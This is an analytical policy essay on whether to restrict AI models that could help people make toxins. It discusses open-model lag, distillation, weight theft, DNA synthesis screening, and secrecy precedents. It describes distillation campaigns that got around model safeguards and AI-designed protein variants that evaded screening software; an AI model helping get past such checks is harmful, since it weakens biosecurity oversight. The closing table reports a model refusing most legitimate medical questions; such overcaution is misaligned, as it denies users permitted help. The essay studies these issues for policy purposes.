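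A careful attacker has a reason to prefer an open model even if it is somewhat worse, because nobody monitors how it is used. Someone who acts in anger will probably use whatever app is already on their phone. Restriction might therefore work best against impulsive or careless people, while the most careful ones switch to an open model as soon as one is good enough.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

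Several groups estimate how far open models lag behind hosted ones by finding when hosted models first reached the scores that the best open models get now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

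| What the tests measure | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute, in Semafor |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
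| Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

A four-month lag is not trivial at the current pace. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Results may differ between public and private tests because some open models have learned the public questions, or because their developers have concentrated on the skills those tests reward. If so, public tests make open models look closer in ability to hosted ones than they are. WMDP, the chemistry test, is also public, so its results could mislead in the same way.

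The estimates don't clearly support the common claim that the gap is closing. *The Open-Weight Problem* put it at about three months and narrowing. Epoch AI also estimated three months, but later estimated four. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

None of these estimates covers biology or chemistry, so the lag for toxins could be longer or shorter. An average lag may also be the wrong measure, because a poisoner only needs an open model that is good enough to help, even if a hosted one is better. If last year's open models already give all the advice a poisoner can use, restricting this year's hosted models won't reduce the danger. If useful advice requires a model better than any open one, restriction delays it until an open model reaches that level. Without trials on toxins, nobody knows which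 is true.

### Distillation and theft

Hosting a model can help competitors catch up. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but they can also distill a competitor's without permission.

Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Both companies publish open-weight models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to crack down on distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The counts come from its own records,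 and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, weakens restricted access even when the provider refuses every dangerous question, because someone else could still use the remaining answers to build a dangerous open model. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the answers it was trained on contain little biology. The new model probably learns to reason better in general and can then make more use of what it already knows about toxins. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over to it.

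Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. In his July statement, Amodei wrote that it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but doesn't make them equal. That is consistent with the estimates above, but China's models might have come nearly as close without distillation. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy American models' hacking skills shortly before releasing it, which suggests that copying helped but doesn't show how much.

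Tighter access seems to help against distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distill Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards and switched to weaker targets, including another American company's best model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. So a company that wants to keep its lead has more reason to limit who can use a model than to offer everyone a filtered version. But vetting keeps out many legitimate users.

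Theft of the weights would end the lag at once, since the thief would have the model itself rather than an imperfect imitation. A government that stole a model might keep it secret, and then poisoners elsewhere would gain nothing. If the thief published it, the result would be the same as an open release, except that the developer wouldn't have chosen the time or prepared for it.

### What six months are worth

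Suppose publishing a model adds a 2% chance of a toxin attack each year, and the developer can either publish it now or keep it restricted for six months. Restricted access adds no risk in this example. The table shows the total added risk over the next five years, in percentage points.

| | Defences stay the same | Better defences arrive after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 1.9 |
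| Publish after six months | 9 | 0.9 |
| Saved by waiting | 1 | 1 |

With the same defences throughout, publishing now means five years at 2%, and waiting means four and a half. The better defences cut the yearly chance to 0.2%. Publishing now then means half a year at 2% and four and a half years at 0.2%, or 1 + 0.9 points. Waiting avoids the dangerous half-year and leaves only the 0.9. (Adding yearly chances slightly overstates the total: five years at 2% give a 9.6% chance of at least one attack.)

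The delay lowers the risk by one point with or without better defences. That is a tenth of the risk without them (first column) and more than half of the risk with them (second column). Without better defences, the world faces the same yearly danger as before, starting six months later. The defences lower the risk much more than the delay does, cutting the risk of publishing now from 10 points to 1.9, so a society that had to choose between the two should choose the defences.

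Restricting access would probably reduce the chance of an attack by less than one percentage point. If a competitor published an equally capable model after four months, the last two months of restriction would achieve nothing, and the reduction would be about 0.67 points. If the hosted model also added a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack because its safeguards sometimes failed, the reduction would be 0.5 points. If there were also a one in ten chance that somebody stole and published the weights on the first day, it would be 0.45 points.

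If open models always stay six months behind restricted ones, restriction delays each new dangerous ability by six months in total, not six months every year. The benefit grows only if the lag grows or if new abilities keep adding new dangers.

Half a point could still be worth having if an attack would kill many people and the delay does users little harm. But the example assumes that better defences arrive within six months, and some take much longer. Amodei writes that defending against an engineered pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, far longer than any of the estimated lags. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so defenders don't need to vaccinate whole populations against them. In this respect, a short delay is easier to justify for toxins than for pandemics, if somebody uses those months to make toxins harder to produce or easier to detect and treat.

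## Whether controls on materials and services can do the work instead

Supporters of open release often argue that withholding a model does little good if sellers don't check their customers. A poisoner who gets no help from a chatbot can still get the materials, so they argue that society should focus on screening customers instead of restricting models.

1. Materials are the real bottleneck, so better advice from a model changes little.
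2. Controls on materials work whoever has the model, including people who run an open-weight model at home.
3. Attention to models lets controls on materials decay.

Testing whether materials are the bottleneck needs evidence about what has stopped attackers in the past, while the claim about decay depends on how legislators and officials spend their time.

### Are materials the bottleneck?

The claim is plausible for synthetic chemical weapons, since the OPCW advisory group listed access to ingredients as one of the obstacles. But the group also listed hands-on skill and didn't say which mattered more. The laboratory trials can't settle the question either, because the researchers supplied the materials.

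Past attacks provide little evidence on whether controls on materials and services can substitute for restricting models. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a medical study in which biological agents accounted for only 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks. With so few cases, nobody can confidently say which barrier has kept them rare. Toxins also come from such different sources that a general claim about their materials is unlikely to be true of all of them.

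A model could increase the number of attacks even if controls made materials hard to get. Suppose 1,000 people want to poison a crowd, half of them have the knowledge, 2% of those can get the materials, and a tenth of the people with both succeed in production and delivery. That gives one successful attack. If a model supplied the missing knowledge to everyone, there would be two. If looser controls let 20% get the materials, the same model would raise the number from 10 to 20. The model doubles the number of attacks in both cases, but the tighter controls reduce the extra attacks from ten to one.

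Tight controls on materials can make a dangerous model much less harmful, so the risk from such a model depends partly on how tight the controls actually are.

### The controls that already exist

Governments use several kinds of control on materials, and most of them are older than chatbots.

| Control | What it requires | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty schedules | Declarations about listed chemicals, and inspections | Governments and chemical companies |
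| Export controls | A licence to send listed chemicals, toxins or equipment abroad | Exporters |
| Rules on holding toxins | Registration, security and background checks for work with listed toxins | Laboratories |
| Chemical-site security | Protection of dangerous chemicals against theft and sabotage | Owners of plants and warehouses |
| Synthesis screening | Checks on orders for DNA or RNA, and on the people who place them | Companies that sell DNA, RNA or the machines that make them |

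The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list the chemicals for governments to watch most closely. The system relies partly on comparing countries' declarations. If one country declares that it exported a listed chemical and the destination country declares no import, inspectors have a reason to ask where it went.

About 90 countries submit these declarations to the OPCW, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, which staff have to type in. The declarations arrive in six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The OPCW's advisers concluded that the organisation lacks the structured data it needs to spot inconsistencies and trends. They recommended using an AI system to read the declarations and make mismatches easier to find, with people checking its work.

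That weakens the case for using the treaty in place of restrictions on models. The treaty was also designed to catch governments and companies, which produce and trade chemicals in amounts large enough to show up in national records. A lone poisoner probably wouldn't appear in those records even if they were perfect.

Export controls have a similar bias. More than 40 countries coordinate theirs through the Australia Group, an informal body that maintains common lists of chemicals, toxins, biological agents and equipment. Licences make it harder for a foreign weapons programme to buy what it needs, but they do little to stop someone who never moves anything across a border.

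Rules on possessing toxins apply more directly to individuals. In the United States, laboratories must register before they work with toxins on a federal list, and the government checks the people who will have access. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a 1989 law that made it a crime to possess biological agents for use as a weapon, with a penalty of up to life in prison. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who hold dangerous agents, even when prosecutors can't prove that they meant to build a weapon. Registration mostly constrains people who are willing to register, and the criminal law usually reaches others only after the police have found a reason to investigate them.

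Governments can let controls on materials lapse, as the United States did with chemical-site security. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and attack. The programme needed periodic renewal, and Congress let it expire in July 2023 after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote to extend it. Congress hadn't restored it two years later. The department continued to offer advice to companies that wanted it but could no longer enforce the standards.

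### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening has attracted the most attention from people who worry about AI. Laboratories can order custom DNA online from companies that make it. Before shipping, a careful company uses software to check the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason for the order.

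Companies began screening synthetic DNA orders voluntarily. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, firms started developing ways to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The paper describes the next two decades as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that recipients buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders.

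On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced those rules with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
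- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards, test screening software and try to fool it, as an attacker might. Under the earlier rules, companies largely vouched for themselves.
- Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

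Outside experts mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises coverage by the journal *Science*, in which Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

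The policy applies only to people who take federal money. Suppliers that also sell to private customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. NTI points out that responsible companies have had to compete with companies that skip the checks, and that a rule tied to federal funding reduces that disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

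There is no agreed measure of how well screening works across the industry, but its supporters don't regard the job as finished. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Advocates of open release who rely on screening today are therefore relying on a safeguard that its own funders expect to need several more years of work.

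The most important limit of synthesis screening is that it checks only orders for genetic material, so it cannot cover every toxin. A developer therefore can't rely on screening alone to show that a model that helps people make toxins is safe to publish.

### Do the controls work whoever has the model?

A big advantage of controls on materials over controls on models is that they don't depend on where a customer got advice. A company can check a DNA order without knowing whether the advice came from a hosted model, an open one, a stolen one or a textbook. The check stays in place after a developer publishes a model's weights.

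The check is independent of the model only if the model can't help someone get past it. Many toxins are proteins, and laboratories can make proteins from DNA instructions. Microsoft researchers ran a test with a different kind of AI, software that designs proteins. They asked whether freely available design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software would fail to recognise. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025 and present them on a project page, *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025).

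Screening software of the time couldn't reliably detect the altered versions of the proteins. The researchers then tested and repaired the software with four companies that sell synthetic DNA. The repaired software was much better at catching the altered versions, especially those most likely to work like the original protein.

The study took place entirely on computers and nobody made the altered proteins, so it doesn't show how many would have been poisonous. It is solid evidence that the software had a weakness, but weaker evidence about how close anyone was to exploiting it.

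The repair isn't a permanent solution either. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which dangerous proteins people might design in future remains a significant challenge. The companies will probably have to keep updating their software as design tools improve, much as makers of antivirus software do.

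The researchers kept the weakness secret until the repairs were widely in place. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and the study's senior author, describes ten months of confidential work with companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers. The researchers copied a practice from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw to the software maker and give it time to fix the problem before they publish.

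The researchers then had to decide how much of the study to release. Some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others feared the details would help an attacker. The researchers published the paper and sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. Anyone who wants the sensitive tiers must apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that can forbid them to share the material. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the system running. The rules allow material to be released once the danger has passed.

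This is vetted access applied to a scientific paper. It is easier to run than vetted access to a popular AI model, because far fewer people need the raw data from one study than want to ask a chatbot about toxicology.

Both sides of the dispute over release can cite the study. It shows that AI can weaken a control on materials, so a developer shouldn't assume that screening will work as well after a release as before. But the design software was already public, and restricting it afterwards would have achieved little. Repairing the screening reduced the danger, and the repair works against anyone who places an order, whatever software they used.

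### Laboratories that people use from a distance

Most controls on materials are based on the assumption that someone who wants to make a poison has to buy ingredients and equipment. Remote laboratories complicate that assumption. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet, and robots and staff at the company's site carry out the experiment. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment based on the results of the last one.

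The OPCW group warned that purchase records for chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture when a customer designs the work with AI and a remote laboratory carries it out. The group also expects automation to reduce the need for hands-on skill. If it does, remote laboratories could weaken both purchase controls and the barrier posed by the need for that skill.

This is still mostly a concern about the future. The group cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified only 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. It also cites a review that concluded the safety and security concerns are manageable if people remain accountable and the computer systems are secure. The group gives no example of anyone using such a laboratory to make a weapon.

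A cloud laboratory also adds a new place to check what customers are making. Its operator handles every material and receives every instruction, so it can see this better than a chemical supplier can. The OPCW group pointed to controls on who can use the laboratory, proof of identity, records of what customers do, and checks on the jobs they submit. Operators could also teach staff to recognise suspicious requests and to know which substances governments control.

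These are much the same tools that the provider of a hosted model has, but a cloud laboratory uses them when someone tries to make something. A request to produce a substance is better evidence of intent than a question about it, and the check works even if the customer planned everything with an open-weight model.

The group's advice would not require operators to do any of this. The group recommended that the OPCW monitor the technology, talk to developers, carry out regular assessments and run practical exercises. That is reasonable for a young industry, but it leaves the quality of the checks to each company. Governments could agree common rules much more easily now, while there are so few companies, than after the industry has grown.

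### Has attention to models let other controls decay?

Recent US policy gives some support to the claim about decay. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the 2024 screening rules. On its page for the ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government told readers to wait for the new version, which appeared 15 months after the order's deadline. Meanwhile, the chemical-site programme had lapsed. During the same period, governments and companies put a great deal of effort into AI.

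But the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. The Senate dispute over chemical sites was about duplicated regulation and had little to do with AI. Screening policy had also moved slowly long before anyone worried about chatbots, as the history by Epstein and colleagues shows. Evidence that attention to models was responsible would have to show that officials took staff, money or legislative time away from controls on materials.

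Concern about AI seems to have revived interest in synthesis screening. The clearest evidence is an open letter to Congress, released on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Its signatories asked legislators to require companies to screen DNA and RNA orders and the machines that make them, and to keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous order to its source.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter with another think tank, the Institute for Progress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did executives of companies that make synthetic DNA, a co-founder of a cloud laboratory company, and three of the *Science* study's 12 authors. The full list of names is in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

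The list also includes people associated with openness in AI. Sayash Kapoor helped develop the marginal risk framework, and Aviya Skowron is head of policy at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. They could sign without conceding anything about models, because the letter describes the evidence on present dangers as "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

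AI companies had an obvious interest in signing, since the rules they asked for would fall on another industry. The DNA companies had one too, because those that already screen would gain if the law made their competitors do the same. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one, but the AI executives' signatures are better evidence that they find screening easy to support than that they see it as a replacement for safeguards on their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to support screening while keeping their own safeguards.

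A narrower version of the decay claim still holds. The signatories wanted checks on synthetic DNA and RNA, but they didn't ask Congress to restore the chemical-site programme or to improve controls on toxins that screening can't detect. Concern about AI has mostly focused on engineered viruses, and the controls it has strengthened are the ones that matter most for viruses. Someone who cares about toxins could fairly complain that toxins have received much less of the new attention.

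### The Cotton and Klobuchar bill

The letter was meant to help a bill already before Congress. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules.

A Senate bill would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check both their orders and their customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). It would exempt clearly harmless products and, unlike the White House policy, would apply whether or not the customer had federal funding. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the May 2025 executive order also called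 for a strategy to reach privately funded buyers. However, an executive order can't easily impose the same duty on a private market.

Neither the bill nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November 2026. Both will expire if they haven't passed when the next Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in that Congress.

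Josh Wentzel of FAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that mandatory screening was "noncontroversial". That is nearly true among experts, but according to Quartz, opponents say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the cost of complying could burden small companies.

The objection about subjective lists has some force, but it applies even more strongly to AI models. A screener judges a specific sequence ordered by an identified customer, while a chatbot's filter has only a few sentences to indicate whether a stranger is a poisoner, a nurse or a crime novelist. Screening also inconveniences far fewer people. The cost to small companies is a more practical problem, because they have fewer orders over which to spread the expense of software and staff. The government could reduce that cost by paying for screening software that any company may use.

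An American law wouldn't bind sellers that deal only with customers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such a law could still influence them, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening policies. Hopkins also warns about gridlock in Congress and companies gaining too much influence over the rules, and the bill's progress so far supports the concern about gridlock.

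### Two barriers

People sometimes treat controls on materials and controls on models as an either-or choice, and an invented example helps show when that is reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a toxin, and that restricting access to models and controlling materials would each stop 80% of them.

| Barriers in place | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Either one alone | 200 |
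| Both, if getting past one doesn't affect the chance of getting past the other | 40 |
| Both, if half the people who get past one also get past the other | 100 |
| Both, if the same people get past both | 200 |

If the barriers are independent, 200 people get past the first and a fifth of those get past the second, which leaves 40. If the people who get past one barrier are exactly the people who get past the other, the second barrier stops nobody new. The number who get through both is

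1,000 × 0.2 × q,

where q is the share of people past the first barrier who also get past the second.

Nobody has measured q for toxins, but it is probably well above 0.2, because training, money and patience help people get past both barriers. A scientist in a respected laboratory might qualify for vetted access to a model and also look like a normal customer to a supplier, while an angry amateur might fail both checks. Two barriers are therefore likely to stop more people than one, but fewer than they would if the barriers were independent, and the people they miss will tend to be the most capable.

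The example also shows why it is hard to say whether the controls are substitutes or complements. Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and independent barriers fit that definition. The next table varies the strength of the controls on materials while restriction still stops 80%.

| Share that controls on materials stop | Get through with open models | Get through with restricted models | Attempts that restriction prevents |
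|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Better controls on materials make restricting models less important, but never worthless. Weak controls on materials are a poor argument for open release, because restricting models prevents more attempts when those controls are weak. The sensible order is to strengthen the controls on materials first and relax the restrictions on models afterwards. The argument for release is much better if the controls on materials are already strong.

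So far the example has made restriction look more effective than it is, because it assumes that people give up when a model refuses to help them. Some will carry on, since the model withholds only advice, whereas a company that refuses to ship an order withholds something the buyer needs.

Suppose instead that nobody gives up, and that sellers' checks stop 80% of people without a model's help but only 60% of people with it, because the model helps them get past the checks. Restriction keeps 80% of people from getting that help. With an open model, 400 of the 1,000 get through. With a restricted one, 240 do, made up of 160 of the 800 without help and 80 of the 200 with it. If sellers then fixed their checks so that the model made no difference, 200 would get through either way.

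In this version, repairing the checks does more than restricting the model, and once the repair is complete, restriction adds nothing. If the repair were partial and the checks stopped 70% of people who had a model's help, 300 would get through with an open model and 220 with a restricted one. The closest real case is the *Science* study, where the repair was large but incomplete. A developer who wants to rely on controls on materials would have to show that they cover the toxins its model could help make and still work against people using the model.

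## What secrecy costs the public and what it protects

Officials can't fix a weak control on materials until somebody tells them about it. Supporters of open release make a similar but broader complaint, that a company keeping a dangerous model to itself also keeps the public ignorant of the danger. That depends on what the company withholds, because it could keep the model's weights secret and still publish a report on what the model can do.

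### Facts, warnings and tools

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The relevant types include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly microbe, and attention hazards, which come from pointing out something dangerous, even if it is already public. A warning about the worst methods makes it faster for someone who wants to do harm to find them among the many possibilities.

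Bostrom also describes systems that work as designed but serve a harmful purpose, such as searchable archives of email. A chatbot that answers a poisoner's questions is a similar case.

So a scientist or a company can withhold at least three kinds of thing.

| What someone withholds | Example | What an attacker would gain from it | What other people would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The genetic sequence of a toxin | One missing detail | A way to check the finding and work on treatments |
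| A warning | A statement that a model helps novices plan a poisoning | A reason to try that model | A chance to repair the weakness, or to vote on it |
| A tool | The model's weights | Answers to any number of questions, including what to do when something fails | Help with study, research and medicine |

An argument for publishing a fact, a warning or a model's weights often fails for the other two. Being already on the internet is a good reason to allow a fact to be printed, but a poor reason to release a model that can pick the relevant fact out of thousands, explain it and answer the next question. People need to hear about a weakness before they can fix it, which supports publishing a warning, but whoever fixes it seldom needs the weights. Students who need help with toxicology have a good claim to use a model, and a provider can host one for them without releasing the weights.

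A company may have good reasons to keep its model's weights private but none to hide its safety test results.

### The argument from public ignorance

The claim that withholding a model leaves the public ignorant needs five premises.

1. People outside the company could reduce the danger if they knew about it.
2. Voters can't judge a policy on dangers that nobody describes to them.
3. Outsiders would catch mistakes that the people keeping the secret have missed.
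4. Restricting a model keeps this knowledge from the public.
5. The public loses more from the secrecy than it gains in safety.

Premise 2 is close to obvious, though voters need to know roughly how dangerous a model is and how often its safeguards fail, not how to make a toxin. Premises 1 and 3 are plausible but depend on which outsiders would do the work. (Some people add that openness makes systems more secure, which is a claim about whether defenders or attackers make better use of what they learn.)

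Premise 4 is the weakest, because a company can keep its weights private and publish everything else it knows, or do the reverse. With Llama 4 Maverick, Meta published the weights but not the results of its trial with novices, so the public has the model without knowing whether those results were worrying or reassuring.

Bostrom thinks the benefits of information are often so large that the best response to a hazard is to ignore it, and that ignorance is frequently more dangerous than knowledge. But he also thinks some knowledge makes things worse, so he doesn't settle premise 5. Two old disputes over botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria make, are useful tests because we now know how they turned out.

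### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University estimated what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. Shortly before their paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the US Department of Health and Human Services called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withdraw it, according to FAS (2005), the newsletter of a scientists' group that campaigns against needless government secrecy.

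The journal waited four weeks and then printed the paper "as originally accepted", McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. Bruce Alberts, the president of the academy, argued in an editorial that the paper contained nothing useful to a terrorist that wasn't already on the web, and that it could help biodefence. HHS still disagreed. Its spokesman said that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences, but HHS couldn't stop publication because the information wasn't classified (Los Angeles Times, *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*). Wein told Fox News that the journal had been right to delay the paper and hear the government out.

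The case supports premise 1 less than one might expect, because the people who had to fix the weakness already knew about it. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said that regulators had raised the scenario with the industry in 2002 and that dairies had been improving security since then. An official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added that a confidential government report in 2004 had also led to changes. Publication may have made some dairies act faster, but nobody at the workshop offered evidence that it had.

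Premise 3 has stronger support. Detlefsen said that the paper exaggerated the danger because Wein had relied on research into other foods. He said government scientists had studied milk itself and got more reassuring results, but admitted that those studies weren't public. If he was right, keeping the studies secret caused the alarm that the industry complained about.

Publication didn't correct the mistake, however. Alberts learned from officials that dairies had improved their processing since 2001, and wrote that the country was probably safer than the paper estimated. The journal still printed the estimate unchanged. Milton Leitenberg, a weapons expert at the University of Maryland who thought the model was wrong, and a colleague offered PNAS a three-page critique. The journal replied that it had no letters section. The *Washington Post* turned the critique down, the *New York Times*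 forwarded it to a letters editor who never answered, and *Nature* didn't reply. This is Leitenberg's account of his own rejections, but it suggests that openness doesn't correct errors unless someone is willing to publish the corrections.

The attention hazard was also real. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers that carried the story, and HHS's attempt to stop the paper probably added to the number. Leitenberg cited a 1999 message in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. This counts against exaggerated warnings more than against warnings in general. Detlefsen preferred a vetting system for sensitive papers, partly so that consumers wouldn't needlessly stop buying milk. Bostrom remarks that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and a trade association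 worried about sales is one such interest.

No attack of the kind the paper described is publicly known, but that is very weak evidence that publishing it was safe. Leitenberg found only two cases between 1945 and 2005 of someone deliberately adding a microbe or toxin to American food, so a long period without an attack was likely whether or not the journal published the paper.

The milk paper is an even weaker guide to releasing a model, because users can ask a model for details that a paper leaves out. Alberts's defence would cover a developer who publishes a report that its model helps novices, provided that the report contains no recipe, but not one who releases the model itself.

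### The toxin that supposedly had no antitoxin

Scientists at California's public health department reported in October 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick baby. It was the first new type in more than 40 years, and they said no available antitoxin worked against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them withhold the genetic sequence, which it would normally have required, in case someone used the sequence to make a weapon.

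The virologist Ron Fouchier asked why the researchers couldn't wait until an antitoxin existed before publishing anything, Branswell reported in *Scientific American*. The journal's editors replied that other scientists needed to know. They published the warning without the sequence, on the understanding that reputable laboratories would still get the data, and planned to add the sequence once there was a treatment.

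NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) describes how Stephen Arnon, the lead scientist behind the report of a new botulinum toxin, put off federal officials who wanted the bacteria that make it to test vaccines and antitoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked in 2011 and received the bacteria in January 2014. A German researcher who asked for the toxin's sequence said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. The researcher thought even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients, and he suspected that the "new" toxin was only a hybrid of known ones.

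He was right. By December 2014 the CDC's early results were reassuring enough for FDA scientists to publish the sequence. The full study appeared in June 2015 and showed that existing antitoxin completely neutralised the toxin in mice and nerve cells. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained in GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that the part of the toxin the immune system recognises closely resembles the same part of a familiar type.

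Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, thought the Californians might have got a different answer because they had used an older, weaker antitoxin, but she told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that this was only a guess. Rival laboratories could have checked details like this in 2013 if they had been able to repeat the test.

The secrecy also made it harder to tell who was responsible for it. California's health department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted that this was untrue. Korch (2014), writing for HHS in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, confirmed that the government had made no such recommendation.

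This is good evidence for premise 3. An alarming claim stood for more than a year because the people who could test it didn't have the material. But those people were a small number of specialists in secure laboratories, and confidential sharing would have served them just as well. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought that printing the warning without the sequence had worked well, but that vetted laboratories should have had both the bacteria and the sequence much sooner. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold sensitive data, or that the secrecy could expire on a set date.

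It is easy to judge Arnon too harshly in hindsight. If the antitoxin had failed, withholding the sequence would look prudent, though refusing to give the CDC the bacteria would look even worse than it does now. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that people who decide whether to censor a paper don't know how likely the outcome they fear is.

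The comparison between a toxin sequence and a language model is limited. One set of experiments could show whether the toxin was a new threat, and the FDA could then publish the sequence with little worry. No single experiment can show whether a model that answers questions about thousands of poisons is a new threat. Millions of people also have ordinary reasons to use a model, while only a few laboratories needed the sequence.

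### Legitimate questions that models refuse

A hosted model's filters block some of those millions of people along with the poisoners, a drawback that neither precedent had. Recent measurements suggest that the number of people blocked can be large.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, soon after its release, on eight sets of medical questions, along with two older Claude models and GPT-5. It counted refusals separately from wrong answers. These are the results for the four sets without images.

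| Questions | Fable 5 refused | The other three models refused |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 0–0.4% |
| Findings of published medical research | 20.0% | 0% |
| Specialist medical exams | 12.4% | 0–0.3% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% | 0% |

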